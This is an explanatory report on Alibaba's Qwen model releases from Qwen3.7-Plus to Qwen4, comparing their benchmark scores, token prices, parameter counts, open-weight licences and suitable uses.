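The team had an advantage on its own benchmark because it trained Qwen-UI-Agent on the same system of phones, though with different tasks. That advantage doesn't explain why Qwen3.7-Plus trailed Gemini. An AI judge decided whether each attempt had succeeded. It agreed with human experts on 92.8% of 666 attempts, so small gaps between models are not reliable evidence of a difference.

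### Qwen3.8-Max: Alibaba's top model gains vision

Qwen3.8-Max accepts text, images and video, whereas Alibaba's strongest model in generation 3.7 did not accept images. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in mid-July and released it on 3 August (van Weelie, 2026, *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max*). According to Alibaba (2026), the new model is a mixture of experts with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token.

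It cost $2.00 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Qwen3.7-Max. Without caching, the earlier example of 1,000 agent calls would still cost $106, compared with $21.60 for Qwen3.7-Plus.

Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.1 on OSWorld-Verified, up from 73.3 for Qwen3.7-Plus, the earlier model in Alibaba's multimodal comparison. Van Weelie objected that using Plus as the baseline exaggerates the improvement. Alibaba had little choice, since Qwen3.7-Max can't take images, but the 12.8-point gain reflects both a new generation and a higher tier.

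Qwen reports that the smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 84.3 on the same test, compared with 63.9 for Qwen3.6-27B. Both have 27 billion parameters, so most of the progress seems to have come from better training rather than greater size.

One of Alibaba's charts suggests a limit to that training. As the Qwen team added practice environments, the model's average score on more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to a peak of 0.725 at about 4,000 environments, then fell to 0.689.

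Alibaba also introduced RecreationBench, in which a model uses an app by clicking and typing, then rebuilds it without seeing its code. The task closely resembles the copying of Apple's Stocks app in June. It is also the closest thing to a direct test of the hybrid agent, which the June benchmarks lacked. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.2, almost the same as the older and smaller Qwen3.6-27B at 29.8, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 47.1. The successful Stocks copy was therefore probably not typical of Qwen3.7-Plus's abilities.

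The new demonstrations were easier to check than those for Qwen3.7-Plus. Over 16 days, Qwen3.8-Max built a command-line tool called oh-my-cli, which Alibaba published on GitHub. By 30 July, the project had 265 commits, none made by a person. In a data-science contest, the model finished ahead of 458 of 526 teams. Alibaba said loosely that it "outperformed human participants", though up to 68 teams did at least as well.

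Outside tests confirmed that Qwen3.8-Max was much better than Qwen3.7-Max but cost more to run. It scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, in fifth place, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max on the same version of the index, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The average cost per task rose from $0.54 to $1.13 despite lower token prices, because the new model wrote many more tokens.

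In September, Alibaba released an updated version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, with extra training for coding and office work, according to TechNode. The same month, Alibaba described an experiment in which Qwen3.8-Max improved itself for more than a month without human involvement. It built the training process, created data, designed experiments and looked for faults over 33 rounds. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) credits this work and other training advances with raising the model's Intelligence Index score from 40 to 45. Both scores are lower than the August score of 58 because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder.

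### Qwen3.8-27B: an alternative to run at home

The Qwen team published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August and those of Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August. They were the first open Qwen releases since April.

The downloadable Max model was a poor substitute for Qwen3.7-Plus because it accepts only text. Qwen says customers who want Max's vision features have to use Alibaba's hosted version. The downloadable model is also far too large for one ordinary server, since its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 4.8 terabytes at two bytes each.

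Its licence also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model, or coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence once that revenue passes $50 million a year.

Qwen3.8-27B was far more useful to people who wanted to run Qwen3.7-Plus on their own computers. It accepts images and video, and its Apache 2.0 licence has none of these conditions. It takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces that to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on some consumer graphics cards, but compression can make a model somewhat worse.

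Qwen compared the two models directly:

| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---:|---:|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 73.3 | 84.3 |
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| WebArena-Verified (website tasks) | 55.3 | 64.8 |
| Vision2Web (web pages from designs) | 42.1 | 62.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software changes) | 57.6 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 34.7 | 30.8 |
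| RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| ERQA (visual reasoning for robots) | 69.8 | 65.5 |

The smaller model was better at carrying out tasks and slightly worse at answering questions. A plausible reason is that a small model can store fewer facts but can still learn from practice how to carry out tasks well. The phone result is effectively a tie, since the 0.9-point difference is about one task.

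These are Alibaba's figures, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives an independent Intelligence Index score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max. The index mostly tests text, so it doesn't confirm the lead in operating a computer.

Less than eleven weeks after the release of Qwen3.7-Plus, companies that couldn't send screenshots to Alibaba Cloud had a Qwen model they could run privately, and it was probably better than Qwen3.7-Plus at most screen work. They would have to supply the hardware and extend the context window from 262,144 tokens to a million themselves.

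### Qwen3.8-Flash and the size of Qwen3.7-Plus

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash, which accepts images, on 26 August. The main part of the model has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. A further 51 billion are in a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, according to 第一财经's *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026). Such a table lets a model store more information with little extra computation.

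The price was 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens, compared with 2 and 8 yuan for Qwen3.7-Plus in Beijing. The 1,000-call example would cost 53 yuan (about $7) instead of 108. Alibaba also published the weights, under its Qwen community licence.

According to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026), a Chinese news report, Qwen3.8-Flash beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 22.5 points on AndroidWorld and by 31.5 on ERQA. Added to the scores Qwen gave for Opus 4.6 that month, these leads imply scores of about 84.5 and 72.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash. Both are higher than Qwen3.7-Plus's scores, which suggests that the Flash tier had caught up with the previous Plus model.

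The release also gave a clue to the size of Qwen3.7-Plus, which Alibaba hadn't announced. 凤凰网 reported that the new model, before its final training stages, beat a Qwen3.7-Plus base model "three times its size" (in translation). The new model has 125 billion parameters, which implies about 375 billion for Qwen3.7-Plus. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists Qwen3.7-Plus in one table as having 397 billion parameters with 17 billion active, although its other tables label it only "closed-source". The open Qwen3.5 model from February has the same parameter counts. Qwen3.7-Plus therefore likely has the same size and perhaps the same basic design as Qwen3.5, with its improvements coming mainly from further training.

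Alibaba said Qwen3.8-Flash cost nearly 90% less to train than Qwen3.7-Plus. Pandaily's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.8-Flash with 6B Active Parameters at One-Ninth Training Cost* puts the training cost at one-ninth of the earlier model's. If Qwen3.7-Plus uses 17 billion parameters per token, the drop to 6 billion would by itself cut the cost to about 35% of the earlier model's. More efficient training, less training data or both must then have cut the remaining cost by about two-thirds.

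On 18 September, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which also accepts audio. It suits jobs that Qwen3.7-Plus can't do properly, such as summarising a recorded meeting from both the slides and the speech. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) gives an input price as low as 0.8 yuan per million tokens. Alibaba reported an average improvement of more than 26% over Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus across 30 tests.

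### Qwen4: a closed top model and a small open one

Qwen4-Max became generally available on 16 November after a limited preview that began on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Like Qwen3.8-Max, it has 2.4 trillion parameters, but it activates only 71 billion of them for each token. It also accepts images and video.

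The main improvement was lower cost. On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. The model used 24% to 35% fewer tokens, and Alibaba cut input prices by 25% and cached-input prices by 70%. The drop in tokens and the 25% price cut would together reduce the cost by about half, so much of the remaining saving probably came from the cheaper cache.

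Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. Stan contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. The return to open weights in August therefore lasted one generation of Max models, though Alibaba promised to keep releasing the weights of smaller models.

It released one of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December. TechNode reports that it accepts text, images and video, has an Apache 2.0 licence and can handle more than a million tokens without the extension that Qwen3.8-27B needs. It should also run much faster, because it has only about 3 billion active parameters. Its developers emphasised office work and code with visual results, such as websites and games. TechNode gives no scores for operating screens, so Qwen3.8-27B was still the better-documented choice for that work.

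### Qwen3.7-Plus in December 2026

Alibaba Cloud was still selling Qwen3.7-Plus in early December at unchanged list prices, equivalent in Singapore to $0.40 for input and $1.60 for output. In Beijing, customers could submit files of requests at half price if they could wait for the results. This suits a company with thousands of photographs to describe, but not an agent that needs each reply before its next step.

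There is no sign of a direct successor to Qwen3.7-Plus. IT168's account of Alibaba's September conference names Max, Flash, 27B and Omni-Flash models in generation 3.8, but no Plus. Alibaba Cloud's customer guide lists Qwen4-Max but still recommends Qwen3.7-Plus as its middle option. Alibaba may yet release a Qwen4-Plus, or it may have decided that a stronger Flash and a cheaper Max leave little need for a model between them.

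For most of the work that Alibaba advertised in June, Qwen3.8-Flash is the natural replacement in the cloud and Qwen3.8-27B on a customer's own hardware. Qwen4-Max makes more sense for long or risky jobs, where one failure can cost more than the tokens. Companies that have thoroughly tested an agent on Qwen3.7-Plus may reasonably keep that model until they can repeat the tests on a newer one.

Qwen4-Max can be cheaper than Qwen3.7-Plus for agents with very long histories. *Qwen4-Max*, from the software directory TrustList, lists the same prices for requests of any length, $1.50 for input and $4.50 for output, whereas the price of Qwen3.7-Plus triples above 256,000 input tokens. A call that reads 290,000 tokens from the explicit cache, stores 10,000 new tokens there and outputs 1,000 tokens costs about 5.5 cents on Qwen3.7-Plus and 4.5 cents on Qwen4-Max.

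Qwen3.7-Plus was far behind other companies' leading models. In September it scored 26 on the Intelligence Index, while the updated Qwen3.8-Max scored 45. Qwen4-Max was stronger still, but according to PyTorchKR it came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published in November. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 beat it on the other 12.
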